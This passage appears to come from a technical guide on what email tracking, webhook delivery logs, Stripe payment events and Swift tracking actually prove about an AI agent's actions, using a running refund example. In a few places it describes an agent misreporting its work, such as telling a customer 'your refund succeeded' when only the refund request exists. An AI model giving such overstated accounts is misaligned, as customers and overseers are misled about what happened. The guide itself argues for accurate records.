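The usual explanation, that Gmail now loads fewer images in advance, is probably incomplete. If at most 6% of opens were false, ending the practice entirely could not have halved the total. Either advance loading had become much more common since Bird's analysis, or Gmail also failed to request images for some emails that people opened. Mailgun's *Gmail open rates suddenly look lower* notes that Gmail has made no public announcement, so senders are guessing at the cause.

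A marketing team can tolerate errors in open tracking by comparing averages over time, but an entry in a change record covers one email to one customer, so averaging can't correct an error there.

### Clicks by security software

A click seems to be better evidence than an open, since somebody has to choose a link. However, many employers and public bodies use security products that follow the links in incoming mail to check for malicious pages. The largest recent counts of such clicks come from companies that sell tools for filtering them out:

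| Source | Period | Clicks judged automatic |
|---|---|---|
| GlueLetter, 130.5 million newsletter clicks | January to October 2025 | 36.5% |
| GlueLetter, 105.4 million newsletter clicks | January to May 2026 | 56.0% |
| Omeda, clicks from 1.77 billion emails of all kinds | January to March 2026 | 87.3% |

The share of clicks that are automatic depends heavily on who receives the email. In GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026*, it was 7% for Gmail addresses, 80% for .edu addresses and 85% for .gov addresses. It also depends on the filter. Omeda, which runs email for media companies, judged more than half of the clicks from Outlook addresses automatic in late 2025, while GlueLetter's figure for early 2026 was 28%. Neither company could see whether a person had clicked, so both estimated their figures from patterns.

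The percentages are also shares of clicks, not emails, which makes them easy to misread. In Omeda's example, a security product follows five links before the message reaches the inbox, and then the recipient clicks one. Five of the six clicks, or 83%, are automatic, yet a person did read the email. A high share of automatic clicks can therefore occur even when many people read the emails, but it is difficult to tell which clicks are theirs.

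Timing helps only a little in telling people's clicks from those of security scanners. A person can tap a link within three seconds of receiving an email, and Omeda finds that some security products scan old messages again a week or a month later. Omeda's ten rules also cover bursts of clicks, known scanners and unusually many network addresses. A sender can add an invisible link as a trap. If something follows it, Omeda discards every other click on that email from the same network address.

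A click from the lamp customer's consumer mail account is reasonable evidence that she saw the shop's email. A click from the warehouse partner's corporate account is much weaker evidence. If the agent emails the warehouse a link labelled "confirm the return", a scanner could follow it before any staff read the email. The shop would do better to put a confirmation button behind a login.

### Readers who leave no event

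Tracking also misses people who read the message, most simply because their mail program doesn't load images. *Utilization of marketing automation tools for delivery of a faculty development curriculum* describes a program that sent 11,560 emails to 120 hospital physicians in 2018 and 2019. The software recorded 39.4% as opened, which the researchers consider an underestimate because the hospital's mail program often didn't load images. According to Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'*, its Mail app may also leave images unloaded if it can't load them privately, for instance because the phone uses a virtual private network.

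Some people learn what they need from an email without opening it. In *Towards an Effective Organization-Wide Bulk Email System* (2023), one recipient deleted a relevant email unopened because the subject line contained all the useful information. Other recipients opened messages only to clear the "unread" mark and read none of the text. If the shop's subject line is "Your refund of 80 euros", a customer who deletes the email unopened would know about the refund but produce no open event. A customer who opens it only to clear the mark would produce an open event without reading the message.

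AI assistants make both missed opens and false opens more likely. Validity notes that Gmail's AI summaries let people get the main points of an email without opening it. An assistant that reads the mailbox directly doesn't need to load images, so it could tell the customer about her refund without triggering an open. One that works through a browser might load the image and follow a link without her seeing the email. The closest value in the read-receipt standard, "processed", would correctly describe the browser case if the mail program sent a receipt at all.

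Researchers have responded by relying less on opens, but the measures they use instead also have limits. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication*, from a large American health study, switched its main measure to clicks after Apple's change in 2021. The paper describes the click rate as very conservative, because the summaries were short and many participants probably read them without following a link.

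A randomized trial published in December 2025, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, used a better measure. It sent clinicians reminders about a database of controlled-drug prescriptions. In the group whose email cited the legal mandate to use the database, the researchers recorded the following:

- the email was delivered to 94.7% of the clinicians;
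- at least 62.3% opened it;
- 34.8% clicked a link.

The researchers call the second figure a lower bound because some mail programs block tracking, but that holds only if automatic opens did not inflate it. They didn't have to rely on this figure because they could also check who had an account with the database. After 60 days, 49.7% of the control group had an account, and the share was 17.4 percentage points higher in the group that got this email.

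The shop can use part of this method by looking at what the customer does next, such as replying or logging in to check her refund. But the researchers needed a control group to attribute the extra accounts to the email, and even then they couldn't tell which clinicians would have signed up anyway. A single customer's login therefore doesn't show that she logged in because of the agent's email.

### Chat and text messages

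*Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of receipt built into chat apps. A server acknowledgement means the company's server has queued the message, a device acknowledgement means the recipient's device has received and decrypted it, and a read receipt means the recipient has opened it. WhatsApp, Signal and Threema let users turn off read receipts but not delivery receipts, which the apps also use to manage encryption keys.

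A device acknowledgement is stronger evidence than a mail service's "delivered" event because it comes from the recipient's own device. But on WhatsApp and Signal, every phone and computer linked to an account sends its own acknowledgement, so the first might come from a device the recipient isn't using, such as a desktop computer in an empty office.

Gegenhuber and colleagues also found that the timing of these receipts can reveal how recipients are using their phones. They sent WhatsApp and Signal users invisible messages, such as reactions to messages that did not exist. The recipients' devices acknowledged them without showing a notification, and the sender needed only the recipient's phone number. On an iPhone running WhatsApp, the acknowledgement took about two seconds with the screen off, one second with it on, and a third of a second with the app open.

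They followed a colleague's journey to work this way, with the colleague's permission. They saw the home computer go offline at 19:28, the phone switch from Wi-Fi to the mobile network, and the phone rejoin Wi-Fi at the office at 19:45. A shop that sends one confirmation learns far less. But an agent that messages the same customers every day and stores each receipt to the millisecond could still build a rough picture of their habits, which is a good reason to discard the precise times.

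Ordinary text messages usually give the sender less information about whether they were read. The program for hospital physicians also sent 9,810 texts, and its researchers could not tell how many were read.

### The privacy case against tracking recipients

Open tracking fills a gap in the shop's change record by collecting data about a customer who only asked for a refund. The data includes when she reads her mail, on what device and roughly where. Unlike hidden tracking, a read receipt gives her a chance to refuse.

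The shop can ask recipients for consent to open tracking, and mail platforms have begun to support this. *Honor your audience's consent for email open tracking* (2026), an announcement by the messaging company Customer.io, describes settings that limit tracking to people who opt in and a page where recipients can grant or withdraw permission.

Asking for consent resolves much of the objection to tracking, provided that customers lose nothing by refusing. But the record will then have gaps wherever customers refuse, and those customers may differ from the rest. Tracking with consent can therefore add evidence to only some entries.

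European regulators treat tracking images much like website cookies. The most detailed guidance comes from CNIL, the French data protection authority, in its *Recommendation on tracking pixels in emails* (2026). It describes email as a personal space and generally requires the recipient's consent before a sender measures individual opens. The sender must explain each purpose in advance, and CNIL recommends asking for consent when the person first gives their address. The recommendation is non-binding, but it explains how CNIL interprets a binding law. Senders had until 14 July 2026 to inform existing contacts and let them object, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). BCLP's *The CNIL publishes its recommendation and requires consent* (2026) notes that CNIL goes further than its European counterparts, so senders elsewhere may face looser rules.

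CNIL exempts a few uses of open tracking from consent, and one is close to the shop's case. If a sender is allowed to track opens so that it can stop mailing inactive addresses, it may also use that data to help show that it met a legal duty to inform the recipient. The exemption covers emails about a service the recipient requested, including payment notices and replies to customer-service requests. CNIL does not list completing an AI agent's record as an exempt use, so the shop would need to identify a specific legal duty to tell the customer about her refund.

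Even then, CNIL says the sender should in principle keep only the date of the latest opening and overwrite it each time the email is opened again. Suppose the customer opens the confirmation on Monday, buys another lamp on Wednesday and opens the email again on Friday. The shop's record would show only Friday, so the shop could not use it to establish that she knew about the refund when she bought the lamp. If the shop needs to know that, it can ask her to reply to the email.

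## Webhook delivery logs

The ticket system sent webhooks about ticket T-18 to the warehouse and the accounting service. These webhooks appear in the ticket system's delivery log but not in the agent's log. A delivery log lists the webhooks a service tried to send and the replies it received. The shop can use the ticket system's log to find out which outside systems received news of the agent's change.

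The shop can also receive webhooks. When the lamp reaches the warehouse, for example, the warehouse's software might send one to announce the return. Unlike a delivery log, which records how another company's server answered a notice, an incoming webhook is that company's own report of what its system did.

### From the closed ticket to the last retry

Services that send webhooks follow similar basic steps but no common rules. In *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics*, a draft that proposes common rules, Panke (2026) observes that every sender publishes its own retry policy, way of marking duplicates and classification of failures.

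To subscribe to webhooks, the accounting service registers a web address, called an endpoint, with the ticket system and selects the types of event to receive. The ticket system issues a secret for checking signatures and sends the endpoint only the selected types. If the accounting service had selected closed tickets but not reopened ones, it would receive no notice that a colleague had reopened T-18. The delivery log would show no failure, because the ticket system had nothing to deliver.

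When the agent closes the ticket, the ticket system creates a record of the event, queues one delivery for each matching endpoint and sends each as an HTTP POST request. Suppose it follows Standard Webhooks, a set of guidelines by a committee with members from Zapier, Twilio and other companies. Willison (2023), in *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, calls it "a loose specification". The request to the warehouse might look like this:

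```
POST /returns HTTP/1.1
Host: hooks.warehouse.example
webhook-id: E-77
webhook-timestamp: 1796464814
webhook-signature: v1,q8RkT2...

{"type": "ticket.closed", "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:13Z",
 "data": {"ticket": "T-18", "refund": "R-52"}}
```

The first header identifies the event and stays the same if the ticket system retries. The second gives the time of the attempt, in seconds since the start of 1970, so it changes with each retry. *Event payload and headers*, from the documentation of 360Learning, a training platform that uses the format, describes both of these headers. The third header lets the receiver check who sent the request.

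The endpoint must answer with a code in the 200s within a time limit. Shopify, a platform for online stores, allows five seconds (*Deliver webhooks through HTTPS*), and GitHub, a platform for software projects, allows ten (*Handling failed webhook deliveries*). If the answer is late, missing or outside the 200s, many senders try again at growing intervals. Resend, an email-sending service that has adopted Standard Webhooks, makes up to eight attempts. According to its *Retries and replays*, the first is immediate, and the others follow after waits of 5 seconds, 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 5 hours, 10 hours and another 10 hours.

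Suppose the shop's ticket system uses this schedule with a ten-second limit. The warehouse answers at once. The accounting service doesn't answer the first request, and it returns the code 503, "service unavailable", to the other seven. The delivery log then has these two rows:

| Event | Endpoint | Attempts | Replies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-77, ticket T-18 closed | Warehouse | 1, at 10:00:14 | 200, after 0.3 seconds | Delivered |
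| E-77, ticket T-18 closed | Accounting service | 8, from 10:00:14 to 13:35:29 the next day | No reply within 10 seconds, then 503 seven times | Failed |

The second row would have read "Pending" for more than 27 hours, so another part of the shop's software has to collect the outcome after the agent has finished, as with a late bounce.

### What the warehouse's 200 shows

The first row is good evidence that a server at the warehouse's registered address received event E-77 at 10:00:14 and answered within the limit. It does not show that the warehouse now expects the lamp. Panke defines an acknowledgement as a signal of receipt, which does not imply that the receiver has processed or even stored the event.

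This gap is almost inevitable because a receiver that follows senders' own instructions returns a 200 before the downstream effect exists. Stripe tells developers to return a 200 before any complex work, such as marking a customer's invoice as paid in an accounting system. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* similarly recommends putting the notice in a queue, replying, and processing it later. An endpoint that did the work first might miss the time limit for replying, and the sender would count the delivery as a failure.

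A server that returns a 200 to a webhook doesn't take on the duty that SMTP places on a receiving mail server. If the warehouse's server returns a 200 and then crashes before saving the notice, the ticket system will not try again, and neither system sends a bounce. Shopify recommends that receivers use a persistent queue, which would survive the crash, but the shop can't tell from the log whether the warehouse has one.

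A success code can even accompany a refusal. GitHub's older guide, *Best practices for integrators*, suggests the codes 201 and 202 for notices that the receiver will not process. Justt, a company that handles payment disputes, says in its *Webhook Retry Mechanism* that it counts any code in the 200s as a success, even if the text of the reply reports a failure. The warehouse could answer "200, unknown order" and the row would still read "Delivered". The shop would notice only if the log kept the text of the reply as well as the code.

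The server that answered may be a relay in front of the warehouse's stock system. Companies often use relays to collect webhooks and pass them on to their software. Panke treats each hop as a separate delivery with its own acknowledgement, so a 200 from a relay confirms only the first hop, just as Postbox's acceptance did for the confirmation email.

The first row is therefore evidence for the second rung of the ladder, "message handed over". For the third, the shop needs the warehouse's software to confirm, in reply to a query or in its own webhook, that it has an expected return for T-18.

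### What the accounting service's failures show

The second row shows that the ticket system made eight attempts and got no success code. The refund may still be in the accounts, because on the first attempt the ticket system sent the request and stopped waiting after ten seconds. Panke classifies such an attempt as a failure "with unknown outcome". The shop is in the same position when a refund request times out.

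The payment company ProcessOut warns of this error in *Webhook delivery and retries*. A receiver that does its work before replying can exceed the five-second limit under load, and ProcessOut then records every delivery as failed "even though your service received and processed the event". Likewise, the accounting service could have booked the refund at 10:00:26, two seconds after the ticket system gave up.

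What a "Failed" entry shows about the receiver depends on the kind of failure. If the two servers never established a connection, the receiver got nothing from that attempt. A 404 means that no endpoint exists at the address, so the notice reached a server but probably not the accounting software. A 500 is harder to interpret because it reports an error during processing, and part of the work may already have been complete. A 503 usually means that the server did not start processing the request. LivePerson's *Response times and disablements* also mentions endpoints that process the notice but return a failure code.

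A careful entry in the shop's change record would be "Eight attempts to notify the accounting service, no success reply, booking unknown". If the agent instead read "Failed" as "not booked" and entered the refund by hand, the ledger might contain two refunds for one lamp.

Repeated failures can also end the subscription. Shopify deletes a subscription after eight consecutive failures if the developer created it through the Admin API. It first emails a warning to the developer's emergency address. Justt disables an endpoint if every delivery to it fails for five days in a row.

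Once the ticket system has disabled the accounting endpoint, it stops attempting deliveries, so later refunds add no failed rows to the log. Someone who looked only at that week's log might think the problem had gone away. The shop therefore needs to save the list of active subscriptions with the delivery log, so that a reader can check whether rows are missing because the endpoint was disabled.

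### Who can read the log, and for how long

The shop can read its ticket system's log because it is the ticket system's customer. Other platforms divide access differently, as GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*, Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* and Shopify's *Troubleshoot webhooks* make clear:

| | GitHub | Stripe | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry shows | The request as sent, its time and the reply | The event, its delivery state, the reply code and the time of the next attempt | The topic, store, reply code, response time and attempt number |
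| Who can read it | Administrators of the repository, owners of the organization, or the people who manage an app | Users of the Stripe account | The developer of the app that receives the webhooks |
| How far back it goes | 3 days | 30 days for the list of events | 7 days |
| Automatic retries | None | Over up to 3 days | 8, over 4 hours |
| Manual resending | Within 3 days | Within 15 days from the dashboard or 30 from the command line | Developers fetch the missing data instead |

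Standard Webhooks has no column because it is a specification, not a service. *Creating Industry-Standard Webhooks with Standard Webhooks* (Wood, 2024) describes guidance on retries and response codes, but each sender still decides how long to keep its log and who may see it.

On Shopify, the biggest obstacle is getting access to the logs. If an agent changes a price in a merchant's store and Shopify notifies five apps, the log entries appear in the dashboards of the apps' developers. The merchant would probably have to ask five companies for them. The log is mainly useful to those developers, who want to know which notifications they missed.

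On GitHub, a repository's administrator can see deliveries to webhooks set up for that repository, but only the people who manage an app, often at another company, can see deliveries to that app. According to AprovanLabs' *GET /orgs/{org}/hooks/{hook_id}/deliveries*, a copy of GitHub's technical reference, users can't list webhooks created by their connected applications, and a connected application can't list webhooks it did not create. If an AI agent closes an issue on GitHub, its operator may therefore be able to list only some of the outside systems that GitHub notified.

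Stripe's permissions carry a different risk, because an agent given a key to collect evidence might also be able to redirect it. A key with permission to read webhook settings can list endpoints but not see the contents of events, while a key with permission to change the settings can read every event on the account and also create or alter endpoints. Stripe recommends protecting the second kind of key like an administrator's password.

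GitHub keeps webhook delivery logs so briefly that if an agent edits a repository on a Friday morning, the entries are gone by Monday afternoon. An operator who wants this evidence has to copy it promptly. A surviving copy of GitHub's *Testing webhooks* gives the earlier limit as 30 days. GitHub says the limit is seven days in the version that companies install on their own servers.

Even a log copied promptly may be incomplete, because Shopify displays only a sample of successful deliveries when most of an app's deliveries succeed. In that case, a missing "200" row is not evidence that a delivery did not happen. Such a log can support the claim that a particular endpoint received a notice, but it lacks coverage, meaning that it can't be relied on to show every action of a given kind.

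### Evidence that arrives late

On 6 March 2026, part of GitHub's webhook service was faulty from 16:16 to 23:28 UTC. GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) reports intermittent errors when users tried to open delivery histories, resend webhooks or list them. The error rate averaged 0.57% of requests to the service and peaked at about 2.73%. GitHub traced the errors to unhealthy infrastructure and fixed them by redeploying the affected services.

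GitHub did not report that any deliveries were late, so the fault delayed only the evidence of them. Because entries expire after three days, those from the evening of 3 March were due to expire during those seven hours, and an operator who had left copying them until the last moment could have lost some. With so few errors, a second request would usually have worked. The greater danger is software that treats an error as an empty list and reports that GitHub notified nobody.

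The webhooks themselves can also be late. Shopify advises developers to compare each webhook's timestamp with the current time if deliveries up to a day late could cause problems for their apps. Its log can also lag by several minutes. If a shop checks for a webhook a minute after an agent's action and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the action didn't trigger one.

### Checking a webhook that the shop receives

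Suppose the warehouse does send the shop a webhook on Tuesday to report that the lamp has arrived. The shop's endpoint is on the public internet, so anyone who finds its address can send it a request. Signatures guard against forged notices, which could lead the agent to approve a refund for goods that nobody returned.

Stripe's method is typical. The sender joins the timestamp, a full stop and the body of the request, then combines the result with the shared secret to produce a short code:

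signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + "." + body)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that computes a code from an input and a secret. Changing a single character of the input changes the code completely, and nobody can compute the right code without the secret. The shop repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. Standard Webhooks puts the event's identifier before the timestamp in the signed input, so the signature protects the identifier too.

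The timestamp prevents a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine webhook and sends it again later. Stripe's software rejects a webhook if the timestamp is more than five minutes old. Each retry gets a new timestamp and signature, so a genuine webhook can arrive two days late and still pass. The shop therefore can't use the signed timestamp as the time of the event and has to look for a separate time in the body. The sample request in GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* contains a signature and a delivery identifier but no timestamp, so a receiver can't reject an old request by its age.

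If the shop wants to check the signature again in a dispute, it must store the request exactly as it arrived. Many web frameworks rearrange the body or change its spacing when they read it, and then the signature no longer matches. The shop also has to keep the old secret after replacing it, because Stripe lets a replaced secret stay active for no more than seven days and a dispute might begin months later.

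Another weakness of a shared secret as evidence is that both sides hold it, so the shop could have produced the warehouse's signature itself. The signature can convince the shop that the webhook came from the warehouse, but not an auditor who suspects the shop. Standard Webhooks also allows public-key signatures, which only the sender can make, and Wood's example of a bank payment notice carries both kinds. Neither kind shows that the contents are true, since the warehouse's software will still sign the webhook if a worker scans the wrong parcel.

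A genuine webhook still has to be matched to the agent's action. Stripe's *List all events* describes fields for the ID of the request that caused an event and for that request's idempotency key. If the shop chose a key before requesting a refund and the reply never arrived, a webhook with the same key would show that the request had taken effect. What the event shows about the money is a separate question about payments. Trace identifiers can also be used to match events to actions where services pass them along.

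### Duplicates and events out of order

As with email, retries create duplicates when a reply gets lost. People can also create duplicates by hand. Resend lets customers replay webhooks that have already succeeded, and Stripe continues its automatic retries even after a manual resend succeeds. Stripe also occasionally creates two events for one change, each with its own identifier.

Receivers handle most duplicates by storing the identifiers of processed events and skipping any that recur. For Stripe's double events, they need to compare the event type and the object it concerns. Panke recommends keeping identifiers for at least 24 hours, which is too short for several real schedules. If the accounting service booked the refund after the first request, deleted E-77 from its records a day later and then recovered in time for the eighth attempt, at 13:35 the next day, it would book the 80 euros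 again. Stripe's retries can continue for three days, and a person can resend an event for up to 30 days.

In the shop's change record, two copies of the warehouse's notice count as one piece of evidence that the lamp came back. An agent that counted notices instead of distinct identifiers might conclude that the customer had returned two lamps.

Retries can also cause events to arrive out of order. If the accounting service subscribes to both closing and reopening events, a colleague might reopen T-18 at 10:03 and the service might accept that notice at once. The earlier notice that the ticket was closed is still waiting for its third attempt, at 10:05:29. If that attempt succeeds, the accounting service will record the open ticket as closed.

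Platforms disagree about how to restore the order of events. Shopify's *About webhooks* recommends sorting by the timestamps in the header or body. Stripe warns against sorting by an event's creation time, because it is accurate only to the second and different events can share the same value. Stripe suggests fetching the object's current state instead, which works whatever order the notices arrive in.

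The contents of a retry may be out of date too. Shopify's *Updates to webhook retry mechanism* states that a retry carries the original data from the time of the event. Stripe offers "snapshot" events, which contain a copy of the object, and "thin" events, which mostly point to the object so that the receiver can fetch the latest version. Stripe recommends thin events for most new software. A snapshot has an advantage for a change record because it preserves the object's state at the time of the event, even if the object has changed since.

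### Filling gaps by polling

Retries cannot repair every gap, so a receiver also needs to poll, which means asking the sender for the events it missed. After an outage, a Stripe customer can request events starting from the last one it received, limited to those that Stripe has failed to deliver or is still trying to deliver. The list goes back 30 days. The customer processes each event, skipping any that a retry has since delivered.

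The filter depends on reply codes. If a server returned 200 and then lost the notice in a crash, Stripe counts the event as delivered and the filter leaves it out. To find such losses, the receiver has to fetch all its events and compare their identifiers with its own records.

GitHub doesn't automatically resend failed webhook deliveries, so the people who manage a webhook have to do it. GitHub recommends a scheduled script that finds deliveries that have failed since its last run and resends them. Because GitHub keeps the delivery log for three days, the script must run at least every three days. This won't work for GitHub's Marketplace and Sponsors webhooks, because their delivery data is visible on the website but not available to software.

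In rare cases, Stripe fails to create an event, so it can't deliver the event or include it in the list. It sends a separate notice that names the missing event type and the affected object, and the receiver must then query the object. Shopify tells developers not to rely on webhooks for their data and recommends a regular job that fetches the important records directly.

Fetching a record gives the receiver only its current state, though, not the steps that led to it. If someone closed T-18, reopened it and closed it again between two queries, the accounting service would see only a closed ticket. A careful receiver polls both the list of events, which keeps those steps, and the objects themselves, which is the only method that works when an event is missing.

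Polling can also leave the sender's log permanently wrong about the result. Suppose the accounting service recovers on the third day, polls the ticket system for closed tickets, finds T-18 and books the refund. The ticket system has recorded only the eight failed deliveries, so its row for E-77 still shows "Failed". To find out whether the refund was booked, the shop has to get the ledger entry from the accounting service.

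## Payment events from request to final settlement

The agent's refund request produced refund R-52 with the status "pending". The shop learns what happens next from payment events, which are notices from a payment processor that a payment, refund or dispute has changed state. They usually come as webhooks, so they can arrive late, twice or out of order. Even an event that reports a completed payment doesn't prove the payment is final, because a customer or a bank can undo it weeks or months later.

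### Card payments and bank debits, state by state

When the customer bought the lamp, her card issuer (the bank that gave her the card) authorised the payment by reserving 80 euros. The shop then captured the payment by claiming the reserved money. In settlement, the money moved through the card network to the processor and on to the shop's bank account.

A bank debit takes money directly from the customer's bank account with her permission. It is slower because her bank doesn't respond immediately. Stripe's *How Payment Intents and Setup Intents work* says processing can take up to a few days, and the payment isn't guaranteed during that time.

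Suppose the shop's processor works like Stripe. The events in Stripe's *Types of events* correspond to these states roughly as follows:

| State | What has happened | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Card: authorised | The issuer has reserved the money | payment_intent.amount_capturable_updated |
| Card: captured | The shop has claimed the money | charge.captured, payment_intent.succeeded |
| Card: settled | The money is available in the shop's balance, then goes to its bank | balance.available, payout.created, payout.paid |
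| Card: refunded | The shop has sent money back | refund.created, charge.refunded, refund.updated |
| Card: disputed | The customer has contested the payment with her bank | charge.dispute.created, charge.dispute.funds_withdrawn, charge.dispute.closed |
| Debit: submitted | The customer's bank has yet to confirm the debit | payment_intent.processing, charge.pending |
| Debit: cleared | The processor treats the money as collected | payment_intent.succeeded, charge.succeeded |
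| Debit: returned | The customer's bank has refused the debit or taken the money back | charge.failed, payment_intent.payment_failed or, later, charge.dispute.created |

A "payment intent" is Stripe's record of a payment from start to finish, and a "charge" is the transaction that moves the money. If a shop authorises and captures a charge in one step, Stripe sends no charge.captured event, because that event only covers charges the shop had left uncaptured.

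Settlement is the hardest state to see for a single sale, because the balance.available event covers the shop's whole balance and one payout can combine many sales. Stripe sends payout.reconciliation_completed once the shop can look up which transactions an automatic payout contained.

Some Stripe events are less final than their names suggest. After checkout.session.completed, a customer's bank debit can still fail and produce checkout.session.async_payment_failed. Stripe sends payout.paid when it expects the money to be available in the shop's bank account, and payout.failed may follow.

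A single failure can also trigger two events. Broadleaf Commerce, which makes software for online shops, notes that failed debits on ACH, the American bank-transfer network, produce both charge.failed and payment_intent.payment_failed. Its software responds to charge.failed. An agent that counted both events would report one failed payment as two.

A bank can return a debit after the money has appeared in the shop's balance. According to *What is a payment failure refund?*, a guide from the accounting software company Synder, Stripe then takes the money back out through a "payment failure refund". Nobody at the shop issued this refund, so a change record that attributed every refund to the shop or its agent would be wrong.

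### What "succeeded" asserts

Stripe says that when a payment intent reaches "succeeded", the funds are in the shop's account and the shop can "confidently fulfill the order". That account is the shop's balance with Stripe, so Stripe is reporting on its own books and is well placed to know. The status doesn't rule out a later dispute.

A payment processor cannot see the customer's bank account, where a refund has to arrive. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe submits the refund to the customer's bank or card issuer, and the customer typically sees a credit about 5 to 10 business days later. A "succeeded" status on a card refund is therefore best read as evidence for the second rung of the ladder, "message handed over".

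In Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, the status "succeeded" means that Stripe expects the refund to arrive in the customer's bank. If the bank sends the money back, perhaps because the account number has a typo, the status changes to "requires_action" and Stripe emails the customer to ask for corrected details.

Stripe's *Create a refund* uses "succeeded" in yet another sense. It says the request returns a refund object "if the refund succeeded", but that object can have the status "pending", as R-52 did, so "succeeded" here means only that the processor created the refund. An agent that reads this reference and then tells a customer "your refund succeeded" is claiming the third rung of the ladder with evidence only for the first.

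### A refund that fails after twelve days

The lamp customer paid by card. Stripe holds a card refund as pending if the shop's available balance is too low to cover it, and this is what happened at 10:00:04 on Saturday 5 December. By the afternoon, the balance had recovered. However, the customer had moved to Canada and closed the bank account behind her card. The events and the entries in the shop's change record might look like this:

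| Date | Event | Entry in the change record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December, 10:00 | refund.created, status "pending" | Refund R-52 of 80 euros created. The processor is holding it. Open. |
| 5 December, 15:40 | refund.updated, status "succeeded" | The processor reports success. The customer's bank has confirmed nothing. Open until 6 January. |
| 11 December | refund.updated, with a reference number | The customer's bank can use the number to trace the refund. Credit still unconfirmed. Open until 6 January. |
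| 17 December | refund.failed, reason "expired_or_canceled_card" | Refund failed. The 80 euros are back in the shop's balance, and the customer is still owed 80 euros. |

The closing date allows up to 30 days for a failed refund to come back. Stripe counts the 30 days from the refund's posting date in one passage and from the request in another. The shop has counted from the posting date, the later of the two, which it assumes was Monday 7 December.

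The reference number of 11 December is a correlation identifier that other organizations can also use. For most card refunds it is an acquirer reference number (ARN), which can take up to seven business days to reach the shop. The customer can give it to her bank, which may have information the processor lacks. But the number shows only that the refund entered the card system, and in this case the money still came back.

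The entry of 17 December should not overwrite the earlier ones, just as a late bounce should not. The failure also affects the agent's other two actions. The confirmation email now contains a false statement, even if its delivery is well documented, and somebody needs to reopen ticket T-18. If the accounting service booked the refund, its ledger needs a correcting entry too.

Stripe notifies a shop of a failed refund only if the shop has subscribed to the right event. It recommends that shops listen for refund.created "at a minimum", but a shop that listened only for that event would never receive refund.failed. Stripe (2024) added refund.failed in October 2024, together with refund.created and refund.updated, to give all refunds the same set of events. Older shop software may listen only for charge.refunded, which reports that a refund was made and has no counterpart for failed refunds.

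A refund can succeed without a credit appearing on the customer's statement. If the shop refunds a payment soon after taking it, the refund may go through as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the statement and has no ARN. The customer might then sincerely complain that she never saw the refund. The shop can check the refund's details, where Stripe lists the type as "reversal".

### Why the reason for a failure matters

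An agent that responded to every refund.failed event by sending the money another way would sometimes pay twice. Stripe attaches a reason to each failure, and the right response depends on it:

- "expired_or_canceled_card" means that the shop needs to find another way to pay, as with the lamp.
- "insufficient_funds" means that the shop's own balance stayed too low for too long.
- "merchant_request" means that the refund failed at the shop's request, so the agent should find out why before trying again.
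- "charge_for_pending_refund_disputed" means that the customer disputed the payment while the refund was pending. Stripe advises the shop to deal with the dispute instead, because a new refund could pay her twice.

Bank debits carry a similar risk. If the shop refunds a customer while her bank is disputing the debit, she may be credited twice for one purchase. The agent's log would show the refund as an ordinary success, and only the dispute event would reveal the second credit.

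Other processors report late failures too. Adyen's *Why did my refund fail?* describes a RefundFailed status for refunds that the card network, the bank or a local payment method rejects. Merchants can find the reason in the payment's transaction events.

### How long an entry has to stay open

The waiting period depends on what the agent did and how the customer paid. The main periods under processors' documentation and the rules of the payment networks are:

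| What could still reverse the entry | Usual waiting period |
|---|---|
| A card refund fails at Stripe | Up to 30 days |
| A customer never supplies bank details for a bank-transfer refund at Stripe | 45 days after the refund's creation |
| A cardholder disputes a Visa or Mastercard payment | Often 120 days, in some cases counted from the expected delivery date |
| A customer reclaims a European (SEPA) direct debit | 8 weeks for any reason, or 13 months if she never authorised it |
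| An American bank returns an ACH debit | Two banking days for most reasons, or 60 days if a consumer says it was unauthorised |

The deadline for disputing a card payment depends on the type of complaint, so 120 days is only a working figure. The two periods for European debits differ so much because the first is for a general right to a refund, while the second applies only if the customer never gave permission for the debit.

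These periods determine when the absence of a refund.failed event counts as evidence that the refund succeeded. On 10 December, it was very weak evidence, because a failure could still have been reported later. If no such event had arrived by 6 January, the shop could have closed the entry with reasonable confidence, but it should first have read back R-52, because a webhook can go missing. A careful closing entry would have been "No failure reported within 30 days", which is still weaker evidence than a confirmation from the customer or her bank.

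The shop could instead close entries early and reopen them when something goes wrong. This is simpler and will usually be right, since Stripe says failed refunds are rare. But people relying on the record couldn't tell a closed entry whose waiting period has passed from one that is only an hour old. The shop can avoid this with almost no effort by marking the entry as open, with a date.

When a payment method doesn't support refunds directly, Stripe emails the customer to ask where to send the money. The refund's data then include when the email was sent, the address it went to and when the request will expire. The refund now depends on the customer reading that email, so a bounce from the address would be an early warning that the refund will fail.

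One action can also have several waiting periods. Suppose the customer bought the lamp on 20 November. The waiting period for R-52 ended when the refund failed on 17 December, but under a 120-day limit she could dispute the original payment until 20 March. If the shop repays her another way in the meantime, it will need evidence of that payment to contest a dispute.

### The Swift tracker, where banks must report back

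The shop decides to send the 80 euros to the customer's new account in Canada by international bank transfer. Most such transfers involve Swift, a network that carries payment instructions between banks. Swift gpi ("global payments innovation") is its service for tracking them, and it relies on an identifier that stays the same from one end of the chain to the other. According to Swift's *What is a UETR?*, this unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR) has 36 characters and works as follows:

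1. The shop's bank generates the UETR and includes it in the payment instruction.
2. Each intermediary bank copies it into the instruction it sends onward. It must not generate a new one.
3. The customer's bank receives the instruction and reports the outcome to Swift's tracker under the same UETR.
4. The tracker notifies the shop's bank.

Before the unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR), banks had to follow a chain of separate references, one for each link. Now all banks that start payments over Swift must provide a UETR, and those further along must be able to handle it. This gives it an advantage over an email's envelope identifier, which survives only as far as the servers that support it.

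The tracker is unusual among the signals in a change record because reporting to it is mandatory. Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Universal Confirmations* explains that since 22 November 2020, supervised financial institutions and payment system participants have had to confirm what happened to each customer payment they receive. They have two business days from the payment's value date. Swift's *Universal confirmations* lists four acceptable answers: the bank has credited the money, rejected it, put it on hold or transferred it to an institution outside Swift.

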